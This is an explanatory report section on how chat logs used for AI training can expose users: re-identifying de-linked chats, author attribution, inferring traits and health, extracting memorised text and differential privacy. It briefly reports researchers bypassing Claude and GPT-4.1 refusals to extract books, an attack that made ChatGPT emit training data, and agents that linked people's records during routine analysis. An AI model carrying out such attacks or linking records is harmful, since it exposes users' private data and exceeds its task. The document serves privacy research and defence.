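The hypothetical nurse's letter is longer and more personal than a typical chat. Even with her name and number masked, an agent could probably identify her if public pages list the hospital's staff and the orchestra's members. Without such pages, it might find several nurses in the town and be unable to tell which one wrote the letter.

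## What can a provider still learn about the author of a de-linked chat?

An outsider who wants to trace the hypothetical nurse's letter needs a web page that mentions her ward or her orchestra. Her provider could instead compare the letter with her other chats, because it may hold dozens of them under an account with her name and email address. She has probably mentioned the night shifts, the twin sister or the cello again in some of them. This makes the provider the best-placed attacker, even if it doesn't want to trace her. A curious employee, a hacker who copied both the accounts and the de-linked chats, or a court that ordered the company to look would have the same advantage.

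How hard it is to identify the author depends on what the provider has kept. If the original letter is still in the log, a search for one distinctive sentence will find it and the account it belongs to. If the nurse has deleted the letter but still uses her account, the provider has to compare the de-linked copy with her other chats and judge whether the same person wrote them. Either kind of match can lead to her name. If she has closed her account and the provider has erased it, there is nothing left to match, but the text may still reveal traits such as her age, gender or country, which together usually fit many people.

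### Matching chats to accounts

Pham and colleagues tested matching directly in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (September 2026). They studied services that relay a user's messages to a provider without revealing who sent them, so the provider sees text with no account attached, much like a chat it has de-linked itself.

Pham and colleagues' benchmark, PromptAnonBench, contains only what users typed. It combines 172,509 conversations by 25,357 users from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with 3,989 conversations from SWE-Chat, in which 146 programmers worked with AI coding agents. Both collections came with detected personal identifiers already filtered out. The researchers also removed web addresses, file paths, usernames and project names from the coding chats.

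The study sorted the chats by date, treating the most recent quarter as anonymous and the earlier chats as the histories of known users. A Google model turned each chat into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. In the simplest attack, called nearest-neighbour matching, a program finds the known user's chat whose embedding is closest to the anonymous chat's and names that user. If the match isn't convincing enough, it gives no name.

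The attack needs the option of matching a chat to nobody because some of the anonymous authors are unknown users, meaning they had no earlier chats. Researchers call this an open-set test and measure its results with two rates. The detection rate is the share of known users for whom the attack correctly matches at least one chat. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom it wrongly matches at least one chat to somebody else. A more lenient cut-off for accepting a match raises both rates.

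At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the attack matched at least one chat for 50% to 75% of about 30 known programmers, and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known WildChat users. Random guessing matched at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users.

The programmers were much easier to match, partly because they had contributed about 27 chats each, compared with seven for WildChat users, and there were far fewer of them to choose from. A programmer may also work on the same project for weeks, so the attack may have matched chats by project rather than by person. The researchers couldn't have told the difference for some chats, because they used the project's name as the author's identity when they had no username. The test included only about 30 people, so each one changes the match rate by about three percentage points.

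The WildChat identities are rough too. Pham and colleagues counted chats as one person's if they had the same scrambled IP address, browser and language settings. This can make the attack look weaker than it is, by counting someone who switched from a laptop to a phone as two people, or stronger, by counting two colleagues with the same browser on the same office connection as one.

Matching worked less well when the known chats were older. Adding more history didn't necessarily help, because it also added more users to choose from. Longer conversations tended to be easier to match. In one example, the attack linked two WildChat conversations from the same user, written five months apart, picking the right one from more than 40,000 candidates.

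### Why rewording barely helps

Pham and colleagues also tried to protect the anonymous chats by changing their text. One tool rewrote everything in a formal style. Another, from a relay service called OpenAnonymity, replaced identifying details with placeholders and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitals. A third, which they designed themselves, added a message at the end of each chat to mislead the embedding model about the topic. None meaningfully lowered the share of users the attack found.

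Part of the reason is that the test counts a user as found if the attack matches any one of her chats, so a defence has to work on all of them. The tools that reword text also keep its subject, as intended. A language model rated how much of the original content survived OpenAnonymity's tool at about 4.8 out of 5 on average. A chat about cello rehearsals keeps that subject after its emoji are removed, and embeddings mainly capture a text's subject.

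Randomly replacing words one at a time made the coding chats unintelligible, but the attack still found roughly 40% to 50% of the programmers.

Rewording worked much better against agents with web search because it removed the details they could look up. A provider that compares a chat with the same user's history may be able to link the two by their similar mix of subjects, without relying on any single detail.

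### Sorting chats by author

A provider that can't match a chat to an account can still try to group de-linked chats by author, which researchers call clustering. Grouping them would in effect restore the kind of shared label that exposed AOL's users.

Pham and colleagues scored the groups with BCubed F, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. For each chat, precision is the share of chats in its group that have the same author, and recall is the share of that author's chats that ended up in the group. Suppose the nurse has four chats in the data, and the program groups two of them with one chat by someone else. For each of those two chats, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. If these were also the averages for the whole collection, the score would be 0.57.

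The actual scores were about 0.45 to 0.6 for the programmers and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines such as random groups. The misleading final message lowered these scores more than the other defences did, but a provider could look for such messages and remove them.

Groups of this quality contain many mistakes, but they could still include several chats by the same author, which an agent like the one Ko and colleagues used could combine.

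### How many of the matches would be right?

When most chats come from people new to the provider, a false acceptance rate of 10% can make nearly all of its matches wrong. Suppose a provider has de-linked chats by 1,000 known users and 100,000 people it has never seen before. With a detection rate and a false acceptance rate of 10% each, it correctly matches 100 users and wrongly matches 10,000 strangers, so only about 1% of its matches are correct.

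| Authors of the de-linked chats | Known users matched correctly | Unknown users matched wrongly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known, 100,000 unknown | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 known, 1,000 unknown | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

A relay service with few regular ChatGPT users would resemble the first row. A provider that de-links its own logs is closer to the second row, because nearly everyone who wrote the chats has an account. But the 99% is misleading, because neither rate counts known users whose chats the attack assigns to the wrong account. This error would probably be the most common one for a large provider.

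Such a provider may have hundreds of millions of accounts, while the WildChat attack had at most 25,357 users to choose from. A provider with 500 million accounts would have about 20,000 times as many candidates, and thousands of them may have asked for help with a letter about night shifts. Better models may not soon make it easier to pick out the right person. Lermen and colleagues got much better results by having a language model reason about the candidates, but when Pham and colleagues had language models re-rank their matches, preliminary results did not improve.

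A real provider, however, has much more data about each user than the benchmark included. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people, who had a median of 75 conversations each. It also examined 7,051 ChatGPT "memories", short notes about a user that ChatGPT draws on in later chats, and found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of them without an explicit request from the user. A provider could use these notes as ready-made profiles to compare with a de-linked chat. If the chat still carries a date, a language or a rough location, the provider can also rule out most accounts before comparing any text.

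Nobody has published a test on a real provider's full set of accounts, so it's unclear which effect is stronger. Matching every chat in a training set to its author by text alone would probably produce many errors. Checking whether one of five suspected people wrote a particular chat is far easier, and closer to what a curious employee or an investigator would want to do.

### Writers the model already knows

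A provider may not need an account history to identify a chat's author if its model has already learned to recognize that person's writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewers behind 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The model also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

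The model did well only with people whose writing it had probably seen a lot of during training. It correctly attributed 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had posted nothing there. This poses little risk to the nurse if she has never published anything. The risk is greater for a blogger or an academic, although Desai and colleagues tested reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments rather than chats. Most chats are short, and the model had more trouble attributing short texts.

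Anyone with the text and a strong model could try to identify the author, but a provider could also check the suggested name against its list of accounts. A list of names helps even when it's incomplete. Given the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of 2,000 sampled reviews, up from 55% without the list, although the list didn't include the true reviewer for about 16% of the sample. A provider with hundreds of millions of accounts couldn't fit all the names into one request, so it would first have to narrow them down. Having another model paraphrase the text gave only partial protection.

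### Inferring age, gender and country

Even without an account to match, a model can guess what kind of person wrote a chat. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer personal traits from public Reddit profiles, and much of the current research follows it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this kind of inference on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The volunteers appear to be the same people Zaman and Hoque studied.

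Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, labeled 34.5% of the 1.24 million donated messages as containing personal information, most often about work, education or habits. The true share may be lower because the model was instructed to treat a question as being about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise. A question about a friend's illness could therefore count as personal information about the user.

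Zaman and Garimella then removed messages in which the model found users stating their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. They used the same model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages, and compared its results with those of two simpler methods. The scores below are F1 scores averaged across groups, weighted by group size.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
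|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model was clearly better than the simpler methods at inferring country and gender, but barely better at age. Country was easier to infer than it might seem, because many of the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and the language is still a clue after statements such as "I am Brazilian" are removed.

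The model identified only half of the 360 women correctly. It labelled 165 of them as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, and it failed to identify the country of about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time.

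In its explanations, the model often inferred that a writer was male from technical questions, American from fluent English, and young from modern software. A model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, but these explanations are consistent with the mistakes it made. A female engineer in Lagos may therefore be harder to profile correctly than a male one, but a company could still harm her by acting on the wrong profile.

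Such errors also limit how much inferred traits help with matching. With the full histories, the model inferred country correctly for 81% of people, gender for 76% and age group for 52%. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right for only about 32%. A provider that searched only the accounts fitting all three guesses would then exclude the true author about two times out of three, so it would do better to treat each guess as weak evidence.

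For most users whose country or gender the model identified correctly, it settled on the answer within the first 5% of their history. For the median user, with 427 messages, that is about 21 messages, which is more than many single chats contain. These results therefore apply best to chats that still share a label or that a provider has grouped by author.

Providers that run other services could combine chats with data from those services. For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Google already holds search histories, YouTube histories and Gemini chats for some users.

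### Health and mental health

Some inferences are harmful because of what they reveal, even if they don't help identify anyone. Zaman and Hoque used Llama 3.3 to search 179,057 ChatGPT conversations for personal health information and found some in about 21%. The category was broad and included diets, exercise and ages given as context for medical questions. The model rated 3.6% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because they named a hospital or a stigmatised condition.

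*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single chat could reveal about the user. In 240 invented conversations, Claude played users based on profiles from an American health survey. The researchers told Claude to treat personal details as private and not to volunteer them. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the user. It got 33% of the facts right with its first guess and 41% with up to three guesses.

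In the most revealing conversation, it recovered 15 of the 21. Together they described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression. Someone at the same hospital might recognise her from that description.

All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health. This is less surprising given that the conversations were about mental health. One of the facts, the user's level of distress, also had only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one.

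Depression severity came up in 86% of the invented conversations but 27% of real counselling transcripts, while age could be guessed from 47% of the invented conversations and 88% of the real transcripts. Wang and colleagues conclude that their study probably overestimated how much users reveal about their mental health and underestimated how much they reveal about their background. Background details are generally more useful for identifying someone, so the study may understate the risk of re-identification.

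### Keeping the link cut

De-linking protects users from the provider only if the provider can't easily reverse it. If the provider replaces each account number with a code, it also has to destroy the table that connects the two, any secret key it used to calculate the codes, and all backups of both. If it calculated the codes from email addresses without a secret key, anyone who knew the method could run it on the nurse's address and find her code. Each chat also needs its own code, because a shared code would group all of a user's chats together. Even without account numbers, exact times could match a chat to the log, so the provider has to remove those too.

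Even after the key is destroyed, someone can still search the log for a sentence from the letter. The provider therefore has to keep staff who work with de-linked chats out of the account logs. The same rule has to apply to AI agents, since Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes linked people's records during routine analysis. Desai and colleagues ran into a related problem in an early test. When they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who had written a text, it quoted the email address of the account's owner, who was the author. For most of their tests, they then used a connection that kept account details away from the model.

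The provider also has to block joint queries, meaning any search or calculation that compares de-linked chats with chats in accounts. This includes comparing embeddings, which providers may already have for other purposes. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, uses summaries and embeddings to find patterns in conversations. If a provider has embeddings of both sets of chats, nearest-neighbour matching takes little extra work.

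For conversations shared with researchers, Zaman and Garimella recommend secure environments with controlled access, contracts that ban re-identification and profiling, and repeated tests of what a model can infer from the filtered text. A provider could apply the same measures to its own staff.

If these controls prevent a provider from connecting a training copy to an account, it can't find the author of a threat it discovers later, and it can't remove a user's chats from the next training run without the user's help. It therefore has a reason to keep a way to reconnect the two, as Anthropic does for chats its systems flag as harmful. A company can't restore a key once every copy has been deleted, but it can grant access or allow a joint query in an afternoon, and its users would have no way of noticing.

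## Can personal data be recovered from a trained model?

A user's words may also end up in the trained model, where controls on who can read logs and training copies don't apply. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study it for as long as they like. What they could learn about the hypothetical nurse depends on how much of her text the model has memorised.

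### How a model comes to memorise

During training, a language model gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. It does this mostly by learning general patterns, for example that a name often follows "Dear". But no general pattern predicts the digits of a particular phone number, so the model can learn to predict them only by memorising them.

Small differences in the probability a model gives each token compound over a whole passage. If a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a 99% probability, it reproduces the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 50% per token, it does so about once in a quadrillion attempts. A model can therefore learn something from a passage even if no one can extract the passage from it.

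*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes memorisation more likely. The researchers tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on public text. They gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the exact next 50 tokens. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training text.

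The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. Larger models also memorised more. On a test set that deliberately over-represented repeated passages, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, while a similar-sized model trained on other text completed only 6%, so good guessing doesn't explain these results.

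An attacker who already knows more of a text can recover more of it. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

The stage of training at which a provider uses chats also matters. A provider first trains a model on a huge amount of mostly public text, often going through it only once. It then tunes the model on much smaller sets of examples, which may include users' chats and which the model may see several times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that texts were easier to identify as training data if the model had seen them late in training or more than once. Chats used for tuning may therefore be more exposed than an ordinary web page. None of the provider statements quoted earlier specifies at which stage the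 company uses chats or how often the model sees each one.

The nurse's letter may be unique, but she might end fifty letters with the same name and phone number. Removing duplicate documents wouldn't help, because the letters differ. Masking should remove the signature, but filters tend to miss the same unusual surnames repeatedly, so if they miss hers in one letter, it may reach the model many times.

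### What each attack would prove

Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training text. Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in the training set. User inference is a form of membership inference that tests whether a particular person contributed to the training set. The attacker doesn't need to have any of the texts that person contributed.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What success would show about the nurse |
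|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model, and perhaps part of a text | What her letter says |
| Membership inference | The letter itself | That somebody's copy of it was in the training set |
| User inference | Other samples of her writing | That some of her text was probably in the training set |

Extraction is the most serious of the three because it can reveal facts the attacker didn't know. But it doesn't prove who entered the text, since the nurse's manager might have pasted the letter into a chatbot to draft a reply.

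The other two attacks reveal little about users of a general chatbot. They would show that the nurse probably used it and that the provider trained on her chats. But if a company tuned a model only on conversations about depression, evidence that it was trained on hers would suggest something about her health.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, extracted training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 texts with the model, selected 1,800 that looked memorised, and checked these against the training data with OpenAI's help. They identified 604 memorised passages, of which 46 named individuals in text other than news and 16 contained private people's contact details. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

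Some of this text came from a single document. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation that appeared on only one page of its training data. It also reproduced an 87-character random string that appeared ten times in one document. A model can therefore memorise a detail that isn't widely known, although repetition within a document makes this more likely.

GPT-2 sometimes combined facts about different people. One output described a real murder from 2013 but named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. An attacker could therefore extract a real name and a real accusation that don't belong together.

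Companies later trained their models to behave like helpful assistants, which seemed to make them repeat less of their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT almost never output long passages of training text, but then discovered an attack that made it do so about 150 times as often. For $200 in usage fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

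The team checked 15,000 of the attack's outputs and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them. This figure doesn't apply to ordinary ChatGPT answers. Of the models the team tested, the attack worked only on ChatGPT. They reported the attack to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

The study also showed that a test can easily miss memorisation. The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT the start of each, as in the GPT-Neo test. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already output all of them.

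### Training on personal records

Web pages differ from chats, so studies of models tuned on personal records are more relevant. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) tuned versions of GPT-2 on human-rights court cases, company emails and reviews of health services. They measured how many personal details from those texts they could extract, excluding any that GPT-2 produced before tuning. They compared ordinary training with masking and with differentially private training, which limits how much one record can affect the model.

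| Treatment of the court cases | Personal details extracted | Right detail picked from 100 candidates | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 70% | 0.96 |
| Differentially private training | 3% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Masking | 0% | 1% | 0.82 |
| Both | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |

The last column shows how often the attack gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

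The zero for masking probably understates the leakage. Lukas and colleagues used the same software to mask names in the training data and to look for names in the model's output, so a name it missed in the first step would probably be missed in the second. The 0.82 shows that masking left enough of the text for someone with a copy of a case to test whether it was in the training set. Someone with a copy of the nurse's letter could possibly do the same after a provider masks her name.

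Even without masking, only about 30% of the personal details the model produced came from the court cases. A stranger who saw a name in its output could not easily have told whether the name was real.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used real German hospital records, including 26,306 discharge summaries. They trained models to write follow-up plans from these summaries, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the output the models were learning to write. A provider may train on chats in a similar way, with the user's message as the input and a good answer as the output.

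Their results show how hard it is to separate memorisation from guessing. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, the text just before a name. Training on the hospital's records didn't make it better at producing the right name on this test, which it did six times before training and six times afterwards. But it produced names that appeared somewhere in the records much more often, with matches rising from 945 to 4,803. The 945 matches before training were presumably mostly common German names.

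Repetition also predicted extraction much less well than in other studies. For one of the models, the number of times a name occurred explained under 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. The models memorised names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, only when the researchers used a learning rate about ten times as high. This is mildly reassuring about the nurse's signature, which, like a header, has little to do with what she asks the chatbot to do.

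Hints in the prompt can also make a model appear to have memorised more than it has. Lukas and colleagues give the example of an email that greets a person whose name is masked and then mentions the website johndoe.com. Any competent model can infer "John Doe" from the web address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a way of measuring leakage that controls for such clues.

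### Recovering the examples used for tuning

Researchers can also recover examples used to tune a model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied two open models whose developers had published their tuning data. They recovered many examples nearly identical to the originals, and some that matched word for word. These included problems used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its answers instead of copying a text. During this stage, some problems became about a million times more probable as model output. A provider that used chats only in reinforcement learning therefore couldn't rule out that users' messages could be recovered from the model.

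Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing strings of characters would have missed at least 90% of what they recovered, so they compared meanings. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths problem with some of the incorrect options changed. It makes sense to count this as a match, as it would for an account of somebody's divorce. But a phone number with two wrong digits identifies the wrong person or nobody, so counting matches by meaning could overstate the risk for contact details.

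The recovered examples were mostly exercises and instructions rather than private chats, and the attack doesn't directly work on closed models. *Hubble* (2025) tested the question more directly by adding invented chat histories to the training data of several models. Models that memorised a chat more strongly assigned a lower probability to the correct description of the user. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a conversation without being better able to describe the user.

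### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Commercial models have more safeguards than open ones, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the text of well-known books from four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

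These figures come from the most successful set-up for each model, so they don't show which company's models leak most. The researchers also mainly chose books that an open-weight model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

The results show that a commercial model can retain a very long text and that training it to refuse doesn't remove the text. We can infer little from them about how likely a model is to retain a chat, because the web contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter but probably no other copy of the nurse's letter.

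Google searched the memorised output of its open-weight Gemma 3 models for personal details and found none, even though its detection tool was designed to flag too much rather than too little (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). This is good evidence that such leaks are rare under Google's test, but the ChatGPT study showed that one kind of test can miss nearly everything that another recovers.

### How reliable is membership inference?

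Membership inference on large models is much less reliable than the 0.96 in the table suggests. Hayes and colleagues ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, some with a given text in the training data and some without it. The attack checked which group's predictions for that text were closer to the target model's.

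The score stayed below 0.7 when the target model had seen its training data only once, in an amount suited to its size, and was 0.553 for the largest model. In a separate test, training on the data ten times raised the score from 0.573 to 0.797. The much higher score for the court cases is probably due to a small training set and repeated passes, so the risk to chats depends heavily on how a provider trains on them.

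Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8 on large models, but their examples of text outside the training data were written after training ended. An attack could do well on these tests just by recognising newer text.

Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 had been in the training set. But half of all the texts they tested had been in it, which is unusually favourable to an attacker. If only 1% had been, then only about 2% of the texts identified on equally strong evidence would have been in the training set.

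None of those 713 texts was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Someone who correctly inferred that the nurse's letter was in the training set would still find it hard to get the model to reproduce it.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the method succeeds on large language models only if the attacker can test multiple documents together. This puts frequent users at greater risk, since they may have contributed hundreds of chats.

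A user inference attack tries to determine whether a person's writing was used to train a model. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes the attack as realistic for models tuned on users' data. The attacker needs only a few samples of the person's writing, which don't have to come from the training data. The study finds that a person's exposure depends on how distinctive their writing is, how much of it the company used and how much the attacker knows. The attack relies on the probabilities the model assigns to a text. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these, but the provider has them, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model.

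### The Lee Luda case

In South Korea, a chatbot answered strangers with other people's private messages. The chatbot, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda (or Iruda), attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. Scatter Lab had built it from conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk that people had submitted to two of its other apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the regulator's decision, the company trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. The regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt those users' names, phone numbers or addresses.

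Scatter Lab also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database, and the chatbot chose its replies from them. If a message included a friend's name or the writer's own address, the chatbot could reveal it to a stranger.

The company also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 messages. The messages contained 22 names without surnames and 34 places without districts or neighbourhoods, and they revealed people's gender and relationships. The regulator found that publishing the messages broke a rule against giving outsiders pseudonymised data with information that could identify someone.

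In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. It decided that a clause about "New Service Development" in the apps' terms didn't amount to explicit consent. The Korea Times (2021) reports that the other people in the conversations had never consented at all. The same problem arises with chatbots, since the nurse's sister never agreed to appear in the chats. A Seoul court ruled in a class action against the company in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

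Lee Luda's replies came from a database, so the case isn't evidence that a model had memorised the messages. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) distinguishes text a model has memorised from text it receives while answering, such as retrieved documents and earlier messages. Many current chatbots use both, so if a chatbot reveals something about another person, the user can't easily tell which source it came from. The source affects the remedy, because Scatter Lab could delete a message from its database, but a provider has no simple way to remove a passage from a trained model.

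### Is a model like a database?

Anthropic tells users that its models "do not store text like a database" and don't have access to the original training data after training. This accurately describes how models work. A model has no list of conversations that someone could search for the nurse's name, and it's far too small to contain all its training text. Barbero and colleagues put the main training data of OLMo 2, one of the models they studied, at 22.4 terabytes. The 13-billion-parameter version takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the training data is more than 800 times as large.

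But text can survive training, and a user might wrongly take Anthropic's statement to mean that none does. One of Anthropic's own models reproduced nearly all of a novel without retrieving it from an outside source. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court has held that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, a ruling now under appeal. Google is more careful in the Gemma report, explaining that a model is in some cases "statistically able to generate such training data".

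A database is also easier to check than a model. Its owner can search for a phone number and either delete it or confirm that it isn't there. If a model doesn't output the number, the model may not have memorised it, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that failing to recover a detail doesn't show that it's gone, since later tuning can change what a model will reveal.

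### Has anyone extracted a user's chats?

No published study appears to have extracted an identifiable user's chats from a frontier model that was trained on them. The closest research uses much simpler systems. For example, *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the notes that a booking bot learned to make about users' requests, such as a request for an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town. Such notes may reveal a preference without identifying the user.

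Most chats would probably be hard to extract. A typical chat is one short text among a great many, it appears only once, and the provider may have masked the names. Hayes and colleagues couldn't practically extract even the training texts they could identify most confidently with their attack.

The lack of a public example is still weak evidence, because outsiders would struggle to recognise a successful extraction. In each of the main extraction studies, researchers could compare the output with a known original.

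| What researchers recovered | What they compared it with |
|---|---|
| Passages from GPT-2 | Web pages and OpenAI's training data |
| Passages from ChatGPT | 9 terabytes of public web text |
| Books from four commercial models | The published books |
| Tuning examples from open models | The developers' published training sets |
| Users' chats from a frontier model | Nothing public; the provider may hold the originals |

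If a model output the nurse's letter word for word, it would look like a letter the chatbot had made up. A web search for the text would find nothing in either case. If the name and phone number were real, a stranger might be able to confirm that she existed, but not that the letter came from her chats. Nasr and colleagues would have missed such a letter too, since they counted only text they could find in public sources.

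Users can recognise their own words, so the nurse could try the experiment herself. But she doesn't know whether the provider selected her chats for training, what it masked or which models it trained on them. If she failed to recover the letter, she still wouldn't know whether the model had been trained on it.

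## Which methods give a privacy guarantee that can be proved?

Differential privacy limits what even a skilled attacker can learn, and a provider can prove that the limit holds before anyone attacks. The error rates of masking tools and failed attempts at extraction only describe what happened in a test, so a more skilled attacker could learn more.

### How differential privacy limits an attacker

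Suppose a provider publishes that 413 of its chats mention epilepsy. Someone who already knows of 412 of them, and knows that the hypothetical nurse's chat is the only other one that might, can conclude that she mentioned epilepsy too. If the provider adds a small random number to the count before publishing it, the attacker can't be sure, because a true count of 412 would have been almost as likely to produce the same figure.

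Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) state the standard definition in *Urania*. Let M be a method that involves some randomness, such as a noisy count or a training run. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

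If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that the nurse's letter is in the data, the published result can multiply his odds by at most e^ε, leaving δ aside. He can therefore become at most 73% sure when ε = 1 (a factor of 2.72) and 99.97% sure when ε = 8 (a factor of 2,981).

| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
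| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits on what an attacker can learn, and real attackers often learn much less. A model with ε = 8 may be quite safe in practice, but only tests could provide evidence of that, because the proof still allows an attacker to become nearly certain about a person's data.

The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a method that picked one chat at random from a million and published it in full would satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million.

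The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever an attacker already knows, and no further analysis of the published result can weaken it. Masked text, on the other hand, can become easier to trace as search agents improve and new web pages appear. But the privacy losses from separate computations add up, so a provider that publishes two results from the same chats, each with ε = 1, can promise only ε = 2 for the pair.

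Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that an attacker could learn without the nurse's data. If thousands of other chats show that her drug causes drowsiness, the attacker can apply that to her. It also can't protect a conversation that a provider hands over nearly as written, because removing her letter from a set of masked chats visibly changes the set. It would not have protected the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the *New York Times* case, or the chats that OpenAI's contractors rate. It suits results computed from many chats, such as a table of counts or a trained model.

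### Clipping, noise and a running total

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to predict each one better. The list of changes for one example is its gradient. The program averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the model. An unusual example, such as a letter with an unfamiliar phone number, can have a large gradient and so a large influence on the model.

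Private training changes the procedure in four ways:

1. The program picks each batch at random, so an attacker doesn't know which batches included a given example.
2. It calculates every example's gradient separately and clips it, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, scaled to that maximum, before adjusting the model.
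4. It keeps a running total of the privacy cost of all the steps, so that the finished model stays within the chosen ε and δ.

Clipping limits how much the nurse's letter can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the letter contributed at all. The useful signal grows with the size of the batch but the amount of noise doesn't, so private training needs very large batches.

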